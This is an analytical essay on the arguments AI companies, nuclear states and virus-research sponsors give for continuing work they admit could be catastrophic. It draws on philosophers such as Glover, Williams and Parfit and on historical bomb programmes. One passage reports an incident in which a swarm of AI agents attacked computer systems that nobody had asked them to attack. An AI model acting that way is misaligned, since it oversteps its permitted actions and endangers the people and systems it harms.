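# How institutions justify proceeding under acknowledged catastrophic risk

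## What do these institutions admit, and what would a justification have to show?

Several kinds of institution do work that they themselves describe as capable of causing a catastrophe. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence are the newest. Governments that keep nuclear weapons and agencies that fund experiments on dangerous viruses have done so for longer. These institutions mostly argue that someone else would do the work anyway, that the benefits are worth the risk, and that they will add protections or stop if the danger grows too great. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made all three arguments in one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great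 benefits, and that safe AI is possible. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The remark about authoritarian states is a version of the *replacement argument*, the claim that abstaining would achieve nothing, or make things worse, because someone else would do the same work. The appeal to great benefits is the *benefit argument*, the claim that the work's expected good exceeds its expected harm, where the size of each outcome is multiplied by its probability. The belief in safe AI and the promise to stop together make up the *conditional-safeguards argument*, the claim that going on is acceptable because the institution will add protections, or stop, if stated conditions arise. Amodei's condition is that Anthropic's beliefs change, and he does not say there what would change them. He also uses the word "infeasible", which must refer to the whole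 field, since the promise in brackets makes sense only if one company can stop. Most of the essay concerns *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so Amodei is not defending full speed.

### The admissions

An *acknowledged catastrophic risk* is a chance of mass death or irreversible harm to society that the institution creating it has publicly stated. An institution that has made such a statement cannot use the easiest defence, which is that nobody knew.

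AI laboratories in this sense are the companies that train *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote on 6 November 2025 in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", after calling the possible upsides "enormous" in the same sentence. Ten months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), predicted in *An Alien Mind* that progress could continue into *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next, better generation of AI, and wrote: "I am concerned no one is prepared for the consequences". Two days after that, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's statement that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. Shane Legg, a co-founder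 of Google DeepMind, gave the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Both remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are personal guesses, and no company has adopted them as its estimate.

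Defence ministries and the governments they serve make a different kind of admission. *Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, so a nuclear state has good reason to advertise the harm it could do. President Emmanuel Macron did so beside a French submarine on 2 March 2026 (the date is from Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe*, 2026). He said that one such vessel "carries firepower equivalent to the sum of all bombs that fell on Europe" in the Second World War, as quoted in *"Forward Deterrence" and the New Age of France's Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from JIIA, a Japanese foreign-policy institute. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces writes in *Time for Strategic Clarity*, "We recognise the destructive power of nuclear weapons". Both statements acknowledge the size of the catastrophe, but neither estimates how likely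 it is that deterrence fails or that someone launches by mistake.

Sponsors of hazardous experiments are mostly public bodies. Anthony Fauci directed the American institute that funded experiments making H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as easier transmission, are usually called *gain-of-function* research. In October 2012 Fauci wrote in the journal *mBio* that another scientist, with worse training and facilities, could use the published results, catch the virus and set off a pandemic. He called this an "unlikely but conceivable turn of events", and recalled having said that the benefits outweigh the risks. Physics laboratories have conceded less. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York asked a group of physicists whether its new particle collider could destroy the Earth, and they found no credible way for it to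 do so. Colliders are a borderline case of acknowledged risk, because laboratories have named the catastrophe in order to rule it out.

### Justification, excuse and explanation

Justifying an act means showing that it was right. An excuse shows that the actor is not to blame even if the act was wrong, for example because they acted in ignorance or had no real choice. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this distinction famous in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956). Explaining an act means only saying what caused it. Money, rivalry and curiosity explain a great deal of dangerous work, but they don't settle whether the work is right or whether anyone is to blame.

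People switch between justification, excuse and explanation without noticing. Elon Musk, who had once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he was building it because "it's happening whether I do it or not" and he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This is incomplete as a justification, because Musk would still have to show that one more participant leaves the world no worse off. It might work as an excuse if he had been unable to stay out, but nobody forced him to take part. He also said that even if the outcome were bad, he would like to be alive to see it, which is purely an explanation. Pachocki is more careful. He says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, but warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

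Critics often respond to these institutions by explaining why they proceed. *Making Sense of the Death Race* offers several explanations, including money and status, habituation to risk, the ordinary optimism of founders, and, it suspects, many executives' failure to feel the truth of what they say about extinction. It gives money less weight than a cynic would. It also observes that AI researchers now cite competition with China, a reason they did not give when OpenAI began. If so, competition with China did not cause the original decision, but it may still be a good reason today, since a rival that was far behind in 2015 may be close now. Whether an argument is sound depends on its premises, which can be true even if someone has selfish reasons for stating them.

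A self-serving motive is still a good reason to check an argument, because someone who profits from a conclusion has little incentive to look for objections to it. Also, people who found the risk intolerable mostly did not start AI companies, so agreement among the heads of those companies is weaker evidence than the same agreement among outsiders would be. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, describes an earlier Amodei essay as a marketing message as well as a warning, but adds that this does not make Amodei insincere, which seems about right. Warnings can also raise suspicions about motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) complains that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture regulators because it talks about danger.

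### The arguments in premises

Each of the three arguments mixes factual and moral claims, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary prose. Here is the replacement argument in a form its defenders could accept.

1. If the institution abstains, others will do the same work about as soon and on about the same scale. (Factual)
2. Those others will do it at least as dangerously. (Factual)
3. The institution's taking part does not make the others faster or more careless. (Factual)
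4. It is permissible to do dangerous work if abstaining would leave the total risk no lower. (Moral)
5. Therefore the institution may proceed.

Together, the three factual premises are a way of passing the *counterfactual test*, which compares total risk in the world with and without the institution taking part. Defenders of the argument often state only one of them. The UK government, for example, writes in *UK nuclear deterrence policy* that "abandoning our deterrent would not lead others to give up their nuclear weapons". The claim is that giving up Britain's missiles would achieve nothing, not that another country would build them instead. The government adds that it would leave Britain and its allies less safe. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because it concerns the institution's effect on its rivals. Competition can push rivals to cut precautions (a *race to the bottom*) or to adopt better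 ones (a *race to the top*). Amodei believes that a careful company can start a race to the top, which would make his version of the argument stronger than the one above, because total risk would fall as a result of Anthropic taking part.

The conditional-safeguards argument needs no rivals at all.

1. At its present stage the work carries a risk below some level L. (Factual)
2. If the risk is about to rise above L, signs of this will appear, and the institution will recognise them in time. (Factual)
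3. The institution will then add protections that keep the risk below L, or it will stop. (Factual)
4. Work that keeps the risk below L is permissible. (Moral)
5. Therefore the institution may proceed for now.

Setting L takes a moral judgment, but whether the work stays under it is a factual question. Premise 3 is an unusual factual claim because people are predicting their own conduct at the moment when they will have the most to lose by stopping. Outsiders can compare that prediction with what happens if there is an *if-then commitment*, a published promise to take a named precaution once a named level of capability or danger is reached. Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed" is much harder to check this way.

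The benefit argument is the most familiar of the three and has the most moral content.

1. The work will bring benefits that the world would otherwise lack, or get much later. (Factual)
2. The work carries a certain probability of a catastrophe of a certain size. (Factual)
3. Given those probabilities, the benefits matter more than the catastrophe. (Moral, once the facts are in)
4. An institution may impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it if the expected good is greater than the expected harm. (Moral)
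5. Therefore the institution may proceed.

The argument is strongest when it concerns the harm done by delay. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people will die during each year of delay who could have been saved. How heavily the catastrophe weighs against this depends partly on whether one accepts the *person-affecting view*, according to which only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so the absence of future generations is not itself a loss. Someone who holds this view will count human extinction as the loss of everyone now alive and of those who will be born in any case, while someone who rejects it can also count all the people who would have lived afterwards. These two people could therefore agree on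 every probability and still disagree about whether to proceed.

Observation cannot settle that disagreement, but it can settle, or at least shift, the factual ones. A *falsifier* is an observation that would show a factual premise of an argument to be false. If a leading developer abandoned a line of work and no rival took it up for twenty years, that would falsify the claim that others would have done it about as soon. If an institution reached the danger level it had published and carried on unchanged, that would falsify the claim that it will act. Moral premises have no falsifiers. People can still test them by applying them to other cases and seeing whether they can accept the results, but two reasonable people can do this and reach different answers. A falsifier also defeats only the argument that rested on the premise, so the conclusion may still hold on other grounds.

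The claim "this work is safe" is harder to test when the risk is catastrophic, because the clearest disproof is the catastrophe itself, and by then the information is useless. The evidence worth looking for appears early, before serious harm is done, such as near misses, warning signs that staff overlooked, and promises that an institution quietly rewrote. In 2026, evidence of this kind helped change Amodei's position. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt, but Amodei judged that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of *misalignment*, meaning a failure to try to do what is right by human standards, "could have caused catastrophic damage". He gave the incident as one of two reasons for concluding that the whole industry must slow down.

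### The case for stopping

The opposing view is that an institution which admits such a risk should stop. It too rests on premises of both kinds.

1. The work carries a chance of catastrophe about as large as its leaders admit. (Factual)
2. Nobody yet knows how to make that chance small while the work continues at anything like its present pace. (Factual)
3. Stopping would lower the total risk, either directly or by giving time for research and for agreement with rivals. (Factual)
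4. No institution may impose a risk of this size on everyone when it could refrain and so lower the danger. (Moral)
5. Therefore the institution should stop until it can show that the risk is small.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* supports the moral premise by comparing AI risk with the risk bridge engineers accept. They aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The lower end of Amodei's range is ten thousand times that, and the outcome would be far worse than a fallen bridge. The engineers' figure rests on long experience with bridges, while the AI figures are guesses, but having to guess at the risk hardly strengthens an institution's position. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that merely slowing down is not enough, just as a driver in thick fog somewhere near the edge of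 the Grand Canyon does not make the journey safe by slowing from 90 km/h to 50.

Amodei replies that the size of the risks depends on how developers build and how societies govern, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disputes it on factual grounds. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible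 without losing. His position therefore depends on what a rival does, and a stricter opponent would reject that condition. Someone who thinks imposing the risk at all is wrong does not need premise 3, and no discovery about China would change their conclusion.

Amodei and Lifland disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Amodei also says that a company should stop if it comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. They differ over how long it will take to make AI safe, which is a factual question, and over what to do while nobody knows. Amodei would continue more slowly, while Lifland would hold off, if rivals allow it, until developers know with high confidence that AI can be built safely.

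## Is an act excused because someone else would do it anyway?

Amodei and Lifland both think that what an American developer should do depends partly on what its foreign rivals would do. Whether those rivals would go ahead is an empirical question. But even if they would, just as soon and on just as large a scale, it is still a moral question whether that makes the work permissible. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly by imagining a scientist who is offered a job at a weapons laboratory.

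### Glover's weapons scientist

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: Glover, 2003) describes a scientist who is about to start work on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Strictly speaking, this is an attempted justification rather than an excuse, because he claims that his choice does no harm.

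Glover points out that somebody is always willing to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber, so the argument that someone else would do it anyway could be used to defend almost anything. Most people therefore don't take it seriously. But Glover judges acts by their consequences, and he thinks the argument is very hard to answer for anyone who does.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that an act benefits or harms people only if it leaves them better or worse off than they would have been had the agent acted differently. He gives the example of a hundred miners trapped by floodwater, who can be lifted out if four people stand on a platform. Five people are available, and the fifth could instead save ten other lives alone. If each rescuer takes credit for an equal share of the hundred, the fifth will think that joining in saves twenty lives and will leave the ten to die,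 even though the other four could have saved the miners without help. By Parfit's standard, a scientist does no harm by accepting the work if refusing would change nothing.

Glover thinks the common reply, "What if everyone did that?", fails. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons, but it would make no difference if every biologist who would otherwise be replaced by someone equally qualified took the job, and the scientist is in that position. One could forbid any mention of what other people will do, but following this rule can be disastrous. A state in a nuclear stand-off might ask what would happen if everyone disarmed, like the answer, disarm alone and be destroyed.

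Glover himself looks at the other effects of taking the job. A scientist who wants to do good could find more useful research. Accepting the job gives the field some respectability among colleagues, while refusing on principle slightly discredits it and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers someone who takes the job in order to work as slowly as the employer will tolerate. That person would have to deceive the employer for years, and Glover doubts that people can confine dishonesty to one part of their lives. An institution that openly says why it is taking part avoids the deception, but it still makes the work more respectable.

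These side effects will usually count against taking the job, but Glover admits that they may favour it on balance if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and has almost no chance of other work. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, says that, for Glover, an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, although acts that seem to make none often do.

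### Williams's George

Bernard Williams had published a similar case in 1973, in a critique of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* reprints it in abridged form. In the case, George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George turns it down, the post will go to a man who has no such objection and will probably pursue the research more zealously than he would.

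A utilitarian will say that George should obviously accept. Williams doubts this answer, but he objects more to the reasoning behind it. On a utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what his rival will do if he refuses as for what he does himself. Williams thinks that each person has a special responsibility for their own acts, and that George's opposition to chemical warfare is part of who he is. If George must set it aside whenever the utilitarian calculation goes against it, other people's projects determine what he does. Williams calls this an attack on George's *integrity*, in the old sense of wholeness.

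The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that Williams leaves George's decision open and denies only that adding up outcomes is enough to settle it. He does not claim that George would act wrongly by accepting, and he does not believe in an absolute ban on such work. People therefore misread the story when they take it, as they often do, as a simple counterexample in which utilitarians tell George to do something wrong.

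Glover compares Williams's position to a line in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which says roughly that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover says that if accepting the job really would lead to less harm, a person who refuses keeps clean hands, but others will probably suffer as a result. He adds that we can admire someone who cannot bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he made the wrong decision. This seems a fair reply to anyone who refuses in order to feel innocent, but it does not quite answer Williams, who was not recommending refusal. Williams's argument is also about people, who have lives and convictions of their own, so it more readily gives an engineer a reason to resign than it gives a company or a ministry a reason to stop.

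### Making nothing worse and making things better

Glover's scientist can claim only that his taking part makes nothing worse, because he expects an equally capable replacement. George can make the stronger claim that his taking part makes things better, because his replacement would do more harm. Musk's remark that AI is happening whether he builds it or not is an example of the weaker claim, and Amodei's belief that a careful company can start a race to the top is an example of the stronger one.

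The strong claim is itself a reason to take part, and with enough lives at stake it might amount to a duty. The weak claim at best removes an objection, so the reason for taking part has to come from somewhere else, such as a salary or a profit, which can look ugly. Another of Williams's characters, Jim, comes upon a soldier who is about to kill twenty villagers and will spare nineteen if Jim shoots one. Many people think Jim may shoot, even if they would normally forbid killing one person to save others. James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, cites a variation by Victor Tadros in which the soldier means to kill only one villager, and will give Jim some jelly beans if Jim does it for him. The villager dies either way, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. If Tadros is right, an act is not always excused by the fact that it makes nothing worse.

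Christensen adds that, unlike Jim, who has to kill the villager to get his jelly beans, an arms exporter gets paid even if rebels destroy the weapons on delivery. He still suspects that the trade is exploitative in some way. A funeral director also earns money from other people's misfortune, but by easing it, while an arms seller profits by contributing to it. This objection has less force against an institution that takes part to reduce the danger, unless the danger is mainly a reason for being in business.

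### Complicity

Someone may object to taking part regardless of what their replacement would do. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, the philosopher John Forge imagines a weapons researcher who protests that she only does experiments and calculations and nobody gets hurt in her laboratory. He answers with his "means principle", which forbids people to knowingly equip others for harm that has no justification. The principle makes no exception for cases where someone else would have equipped them instead.

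The principle is therefore a good answer to the weak claim, for those who accept it, but it answers the strong claim less well. If George could delay a new nerve gas by ten years by taking the job, forbidding him to take it would protect his moral record but not the people the gas would kill. One could reply that slowing the research justifies his part in it, but that would again justify the act by comparing outcomes. The principle also fits weapons research better than AI or virus research, where the catastrophe would be an accident or a misuse rather than the purpose of the work.

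Forge also points out that weapons research produces designs, which do not wear out. This matters even to people who care only about outcomes. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented his rifle in 1946 to defend his country. Sixty years later he said that it upset him to see people use it to kill peaceful civilians. People can likewise use a published scientific method or a copied AI model for purposes its maker did not intend, long after it was made. An institution that estimates the effect of taking part therefore has to include what other people will later do with its work.

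### Small effects, refusals and groups

Institutions sometimes say that their contribution to a danger is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred hungry bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty and change their method. Each lunch has a hundred beans, and each bandit now takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, though the village is as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

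Parfit argues similarly about small probabilities. It may be reasonable for an engineer to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million. If every component of every nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each day, and engineers ignored them all, a disaster would happen fairly soon.

Neither argument works when someone else would do all of the same harm instead. Suppose that a reserve bandit is waiting outside the village to take any bean that one of the hundred leaves behind. A bandit who refrains then saves nobody even a fraction of a lunch, and so is in the same position as the weapons scientist. Divisibility therefore counts against an institution that adds a little danger to the world only if nobody else would have added that danger in its place.

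A refusal might also encourage other refusals. Glover calls this kind of effect a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and so leads to more sales. Williams doubts that George's refusal would have this effect, saying that George is not a sufficiently public figure to set a precedent and that other chemists have probably made up their minds already. Glover concedes much the same about obscure scientists, but thinks a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have mattered a great deal. Leading AI companies and nuclear states are much closer to Russell than to George in prominence, so their refusals would be widely reported, although a rival might respond by hurrying to take their place. If a refusal did persuade others, an institution that says "someone else would do it" would have some control over whether that was true.

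Several acts can together cause great harm even if none of them does harm on its own. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined two men shooting him at the same moment, with either bullet enough to kill him. Each man can truthfully say that his shot made no difference, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He proposed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To avoid blaming bystanders, he defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Two AI laboratories would both belong to such a group if each justified proceeding by saying the other would do so anyway.

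Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that "the mistake was mine". He now said that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but that neither does if judged only by what his own shot changed. Whether either deserves blame depends instead on what he believed and intended. A gunman who expected his bullet to be the one that killed is as guilty as any attempted murderer. If the two had agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong in making the agreement, because it made the other likely to fire.

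The revised view is still demanding. Suppose the total risk is 20% whether one laboratory builds or both do, and zero if neither does. Refusing cannot raise the risk, and it eliminates the risk if the other laboratory also refuses. Parfit's reasoning implies that, on risk alone, a laboratory should refuse if there is even a slight chance that the other will too. The weak claim can therefore justify building only if the other laboratory is certain to go ahead.

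The strong claim raises a harder problem. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that two laboratories are safer than one because each checks the other's work.

| Total risk of catastrophe | Laboratory B builds | Laboratory B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A builds | 15% | 20% |
| Laboratory A refuses | 20% | 0% |

If B is certain to build, A lowers the risk from 20% to 15% by building too, and the same holds for B if A is certain to build. If both build for this reason, they leave the world with a 15% risk that they could have removed by both refusing. Refusing alone would raise the risk, so A has to estimate how likely B is to refuse. If the two choose independently and p is the chance that B refuses, the risk is 20% × (1 − p) if A refuses, and 15% × (1 − p) + 20% × p if A builds. A should therefore refuse if it thinks p is above 20%, the point at which the two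 risks are equal. A could also talk to B, and Parfit wrote in 1984 that someone who could have persuaded the group to do better ought to have done so, even if his own act was the best available given what the others did.

### The inconsequence argument for arms sales

Governments use the replacement argument to defend selling weapons to repressive regimes. In September 2014 the Hong Kong police fired tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British firm had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen calls this defence the *inconsequence argument* and tries to answer it without giving up the idea that consequences are what matter.

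Christensen first argues that the seller would have to know that other suppliers could provide the same weapons, in the same quantities, at the same time and at the same price. If Britain sells to Bahrain more cheaply than the United States would, Bahrain has money left over, perhaps for more weapons. Customers also tend to choose a supplier because it offers something that others don't, so Christensen thinks the seller should start by presuming that the sale will make a difference. In 2015 Britain licensed sales of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong with no limit on quantity. Because the government didn't know how much it had allowed the firm to sell, it could hardly know that the sales would change nothing.

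Christensen also distinguishes sellers who would stop if they learned that their sales made a difference from those who would carry on regardless. Only the first group relies on the inconsequence argument, since the second would sell even if it were false. He admits that outsiders can seldom tell which kind of seller they are dealing with, because a government that refuses a licence may be worried about its allies or voters rather than the regime's victims.

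Christensen's main objection in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* applies even when the seller has all the facts right. When a foreign government courts a brutal regime, the people living under that regime can reasonably conclude that the government gives their lives little weight. He calls the distress this causes an *expressed harm*. He explains that a regime that buys a set of weapons from one state will not buy the same set from another, but several states can make offers or invite the regime to arms fairs at the same time, and each offer or invitation is a further insult. The inconsequence argument therefore fails for these harms, although he accepts that they are not decisive and that a government could weigh them against other benefits.

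An insult matters little compared with mass death, so expressed harm will not decide many arguments about catastrophic risk. The distinction between harms that replace one another and harms that add up is much more useful. George's laboratory has one vacancy, so if he takes the job, his rival can't. But when an institution starts a new AI laboratory or virus programme, its rivals can carry on as before, so any harm it does can add to theirs.

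### The counterfactual test

To put numbers into the counterfactual test, one needs three quantities:

- q is the chance that others will build the dangerous thing if the institution abstains.
- R is the chance of catastrophe if those others build it.
- J is the total chance of catastrophe if the institution joins in, counting everybody's work.

If there is no risk when nobody builds, then a catastrophe can happen after the institution abstains only if others build and their work goes wrong. The chance of that is q × R. On risk alone, joining is therefore justified only if J is less than q × R, which is also what the strong claim requires. If the two are equal, joining makes nothing worse, so the weak claim is true but the strong claim is not. Suppose others are 90% likely to build and their work would carry a 20% risk. Then J has to be below 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%.

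The easiest mistake is to compare one's own product with a rival's. A company might estimate that its own system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, against 20% for the rival's, and conclude that the world is better off with the company in the race. But J is the risk of a world that contains both builders. If the rival behaves exactly as before and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.82, or about 78%. J is then about 22%, which is worse than 18%, even though the company's product is four times safer than the rival's. The result depends on how the rival reacts:

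| What the rival does when the company joins | J | Below 18%? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up completely | 5% | Yes |
| Becomes more careful, so that its risk falls from 20% to 10% | About 14% | Yes |
| Carries on as before | About 22% | No |
| Hurries, so that its risk rises from 20% to 30% | About 31% | No |

Independence is a simplification, since one failure might make another more or less likely. But if the rival's risk stays the same, J cannot fall below 18% however the failures are related, even if the company's own product is perfectly safe. To lower J further, the company has to change what the rival does or protect people from what the rival builds. In this example, just to offset its own 5% risk, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to about 15%, or the chance that the rival builds at all from 90% to about 68%. Whether careful institutions have that much influence is an empirical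 question.

Someone who accepts Forge's means principle could still object to joining if J were 10%, so passing the test doesn't answer every objection. The benefit argument also isn't ruled out by failing the test.

The test's result also depends on what the institution would do if it abstained. It could close quietly, or it could follow Glover's suggestion and campaign against the work, perhaps for laws that bind its rivals. If campaigning would reduce q from 90% to 60%, the threshold would drop to 12%. A company that had brought J down to 15% would then fail the test, although it would pass if the alternative were to close quietly.

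## Would someone else in fact build it, and how soon?

In the counterfactual test, q is the chance that others will build the dangerous thing if the institution abstains. People who say "someone else will" usually mean that q is close to 1, and often it probably is. But they also need to say how much later other builders would finish and how careful those builders would be.

In the earlier example, others were 90% likely to build and their work carried a 20% risk, so an institution that joined had to keep the total risk below 18%. If its absence would also delay the technology by five years, and safety research would lower the risk by a tenth in each of those years, the risk falls from 20% to about 12% and the threshold from 18% to about 11%. If the replacement is more reckless and its risk starts at 30%, the threshold after the same delay is about 16%. An institution that has estimated only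 q therefore can't tell whether it should join. Past cases offer some evidence about probability, delay and care, although nobody can observe what would have happened if an institution had abstained.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many of the scientists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. According to HistoryNet, German physicists had also begun uranium research two years before the Americans, and after an Allied raid they quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which one kind of reactor uses. In *Scientists and War*, Crowley (2004) quotes the historian Daniel Kevles as saying that the Allies were willing to develop the bomb "to prevent being beaten to the punch by the Nazis".

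According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and never organised an industrial programme like the Manhattan Project. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) writes that British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, but made no great effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. Preston (2017) attributes the error to fragmentary intelligence and fear of the worst case. Reasoning this way was sensible in 1941, when underestimating Hitler could have meant losing the war, but much less so by 1944.

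In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, which General Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project had sent to assess Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, captured papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* records that the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. Work on the American bomb continued, though its first test was still eight months away. Planners had already considered other targets. The first recorded discussion of where to use the bomb, on 5 May 1943, favoured a Japanese fleet, according to IEER's *always the target*.

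Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls thinking that if the Americans needed so long, the Germans could hardly build a bomb first. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He wondered why colleagues with the same motive stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. CERN Courier also calls it remarkable that so few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to go on.

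Rotblat may not have left purely out of conscience. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. A diplomatic quarrel over French scientists had made it convenient to remove anyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. In a comment on the same article, Groves's biographer, Stan Norris, writes that Groves tried to limit news of the German bomb project's failure so that the scientists would keep working. If that is right, some of Rotblat's colleagues were relying on the premise that Germany might build a bomb while their own employer was stopping them from checking it.

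If the Allies had not built the atomic bomb, Hitler would still not have had one. The Soviet Union probably would have built one eventually, but the first bomb it tested, in 1949, copied an American design supplied by spies. Without that design, and without Hiroshima, which led Stalin to make the bomb his highest priority, Soviet scientists would surely have taken longer, perhaps by several years. Britain might have built one too, since its scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The Allies were therefore wrong about who else would build the bomb and how soon, but probably right that someone would.

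### The hydrogen bomb

American intelligence had overestimated the German programme and then underestimated the Soviet one. The Soviet test of August 1949 came years before most analysts expected and prompted calls for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. In the committee's report of 30 October 1949, all eight members present opposed the programme, although they thought it had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Six of them saw holding back as an opportunity to provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the bomb.

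President Harry Truman decided the other way on 31 January 1950. By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. Whether the Russians could build it is a different question from whether they would if the United States held back.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, from building it. In his account, they already understood what the weapon could do and would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of "stupidity or weakness". Sakharov was 28 when the Americans debated whether to build the bomb, and he had no direct knowledge of Stalin's thinking. But he is probably right that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead,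 because Soviet physicists had been studying the idea since 1946 and he proposed his first design in 1948.

The six members of the committee's majority had not relied on Soviet restraint, though many people take Sakharov's testimony to refute the committee. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Russians from making one, and that if the Russians did use one, America's large stock of atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively. Their case depended on how much the United States would lose by delaying. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much less powerful design in August 1953, and did not test one comparable in principle to the American device until November 1955.

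Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. It could have watched for a Soviet test, which Fermi and Rabi had said would probably be detectable, and then caught up quickly. Meanwhile it would have had fission bombs as powerful as the Soviet design of 1953. York knew in hindsight how fast the Soviet work had gone, which nobody in Washington could have known in 1950. Still, his argument is compatible with Sakharov's. American restraint would probably not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but it might have delayed the weapon on both sides by a few years without much danger to the United States.

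### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ended offensive research and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers considered germs unreliable on the battlefield and thought nuclear weapons a sufficient deterrent. Some also worried, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had warned, that American research would teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. If so, continuing the research could have made others more likely to build the weapon, whereas the replacement argument assumes they would build it anyway.

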